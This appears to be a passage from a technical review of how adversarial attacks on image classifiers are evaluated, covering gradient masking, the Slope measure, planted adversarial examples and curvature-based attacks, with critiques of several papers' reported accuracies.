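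A control experiment gave much better evidence on another compression model, Hyperprior. Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's gradient with a random vector and ran PGD for 400 steps at 16/255. Accuracy was 76.58%, compared with 77.84% using the real gradient, so the real gradient was no better than a random one. They then trained a second network to imitate Hyperprior and used that network's gradient, while still running Hyperprior to compute the loss. At 4/255, this lowered accuracy from 78.84% to 0.98%. The random-vector control can detect a useless gradient but not a partly useful one, such as the gradient of a network with injected noise.

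### Comparing the predicted and actual loss

A more direct test is to take a step along the gradient and see whether the loss rises as predicted. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Slope*, turn this into a number. For a step of η in each pixel value, δ = η · sign(g), their measure is

S = η‖g‖₁ / (ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x))

One test is to divide the rise in loss that the gradient predicts by the actual rise. The ratio is 1 for a linear loss, and between 0 and 1 if the loss rises more than predicted. A ratio of zero or less means that the gradient has vanished or that the loss fell.

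On example images, S was 1.188 for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and 0.260 for an ordinary one, so the loss rose by 84% of the predicted amount on the first and by nearly four times the predicted amount on the second. For a defense that keeps only the most active units in each layer, S was −0.002, so the loss fell by 500 times the predicted rise. For defensive distillation, a defense that produces extremely confident outputs, S was 0.000 with the cross-entropy and 1.003 with a loss computed from the raw scores. The same failure occurred on the ballot networks, and the same change of loss fixed it.

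Pintor and colleagues mistakenly treat any S of 1 or more as ideal. For the loss 8t(1 − t) from the discussion of single-step training, where t is the fraction of the full step, the predicted rise at t = 0.99 is 7.92 and the actual rise is about 0.08. S is therefore 100, although the gradient was almost useless. Dividing the actual rise by the predicted one would avoid this, because a useless step would score close to zero.

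The measure also depends on the length of the step. Pintor and colleagues used at most 0.01 per pixel, or about 2.6/255. If the full step is 8/255, the same loss gives S = 1.5 at 2.6/255, and the test misses the later fall. Testing at the full radius, as PertAlign does during training, would catch it. Like any measure based on one loss, S can't show that a different loss would have worked better.

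Guesmi and Shafique ran a related check on DRIFT. They compared the slope that the computed gradient predicts along random directions with the slope they measured by evaluating the loss at nearby points. They call the median mismatch small, at 0.005 to 0.008 depending on the step, but the slope along a random direction is only about 0.0043. If the computed gradient were a random vector of the right length, the median mismatch would be about 0.004, so this check provides no evidence that the gradients are informative. Measuring along the gradient, where the slope should be about 1.67, would be far more sensitive.

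Some failures come from the attack's code rather than the loss surface. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, runs another library's PGD against a CIFAR-10 classifier with a very noisy loss, and accuracy stays at 100%. PGD can pass through an adversarial example and leave it, so an implementation that returns only the last point will report a failure. SecML-Torch returns the best point instead. The tutorial takes the term "silent failures" for such cases from later work by Pintor and colleagues, who proposed indicators of attack failure in 2022. Another simple check is to count the steps with a zero gradient, as Mahmood and colleagues did.

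### Planting adversarial examples

All these tests check for symptoms of a failed attack. In 2022, Zimmermann and colleagues proposed testing the attack on a problem with a known answer. The evaluator slightly modifies the defended network so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example within the allowed region, then runs the same attack on the modified network. If the attack doesn't find these examples, its failure on the original network is not evidence of robustness.

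The evaluator can run this test without guessing how the gradients might be misleading. But an attack that passes may still fail on the original network, where the adversarial examples can be harder to reach. For example, an attack with twenty random starts will probably find a planted example that one start in ten reaches, but will usually miss a real one that only one in a hundred reaches.

### Attacks that use curvature

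If curvature makes gradients misleading, an attack that accounts for it might do better. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, observe that adversarially trained networks have very small gradients near the data. The quadratic term ½δᵀHδ then dominates, and it is largest along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. They estimate this direction by taking a short random step ξd and computing the gradient there, which is approximately g + ξHd. If g is close to zero, this is one round of power iteration.

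The attack averages the gradient over many random steps to make the estimate less random. This defeats the original idea, because the steps average to zero, so Hd does too, and to second order only g remains. The attack then follows the gradient of a smoothed loss, much as EoT does for networks with internal noise. Smoothing can help an attack get past kinks and flat patches, but it doesn't make the attack follow the direction of greatest curvature.

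Smoothing made the attack much stronger in one setting on MNIST. Li and colleagues trained a network against ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.3 and attacked it with ℓ2 perturbations of length 4. Accuracy was 92.8% under ordinary PGD and 0.0% under their attack. In the ℓ∞ norm used for training, their attack lowered accuracy only to 91.3%, compared with 92.5% under PGD. They present the ℓ2 result as a failure of adversarial training to protect against a second norm, but it is also a case of gradient masking, since PGD missed nearly every adversarial example. They saw nothing similar on CIFAR-10. They could not compare their attack with AutoAttack, which came later.

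Each step of Qian and colleagues' attack is a multiple of H⁻¹g, where H is the Hessian and g is the gradient. They approximate H⁻¹g with a combination of g, Hg, H²g and so on, computing each product from differences between gradients. The slope of the quadratic approximation is zero after a step of −H⁻¹g, which leads to the lowest point if the surface curves upward. Their step has the opposite sign, so it goes uphill.

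Dividing the gradient by the curvature shrinks the step most in the directions where the loss curves most, and those can be the directions that would raise it most. For the loss δ₁ + δ₂ + 0.05δ₁² + 5δ₂², H⁻¹g at δ = 0 is (10, 0.1), so the first step is almost entirely along δ₁. Moving δ₁ to 1 raises the loss by 1.05, while moving δ₂ to 1 would raise it by 6.

These are their accuracies for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

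| Training | PGD | AutoAttack | Second-order attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 42.86% | 40.59% | 38.19% |
| TRADES | 45.38% | 41.34% | 40.26% |
| SOAR | 56.06% | 19.66% | 35.45% |
| Second-order examples | 54.72% | 45.98% | 49.27% |

The second-order attack beat AutoAttack by 2.4 points on the PGD-trained network and by 1.1 on the TRADES-trained one, but it was 3.3 points weaker than AutoAttack on the network trained against it. On ImageNet-100, Qian and colleagues report a larger gain for a PGD-trained network, whose accuracy was 40.31% under the second-order attack and 48.66% under AutoAttack.

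Some of the reported figures cast doubt on these gains. The PGD-trained network's accuracies on clean images and under PGD, 80.64% and 42.86%, exactly match those Ma and colleagues published for a smaller network, a ResNet-10. One part of AutoAttack alone had reduced that ResNet-10 to 38.99%. If the figures describe the same network, the full ensemble can't leave its accuracy at 40.59%, and the gain over AutoAttack is at most 0.8 points. Qian and colleagues' MNIST results also include a SOAR network with accuracies of 87.95%, 56.06% and 18.25%, which are Ma and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-10.

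The comparison with PGD also leaves out how much computation each iteration takes. Qian and colleagues report that their attack needs fewer than 4 iterations, while PGD takes 7 to 20. But at the approximation accuracy they recommend, each iteration on CIFAR-10 uses 65 to 117 Hessian products, each of which needs another gradient computation. Four iterations would therefore take about 260 to 470 gradient computations, compared with 20 for PGD-20.

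SOAR is the most informative case because its gradients clearly misled PGD. Using curvature lowered SOAR's accuracy by 21 points, so the Hessian supplied information that the cross-entropy gradient lacked. AutoAttack lowered it by another 16 points, and its most effective component against SOAR used only first derivatives, though of a loss other than cross-entropy.
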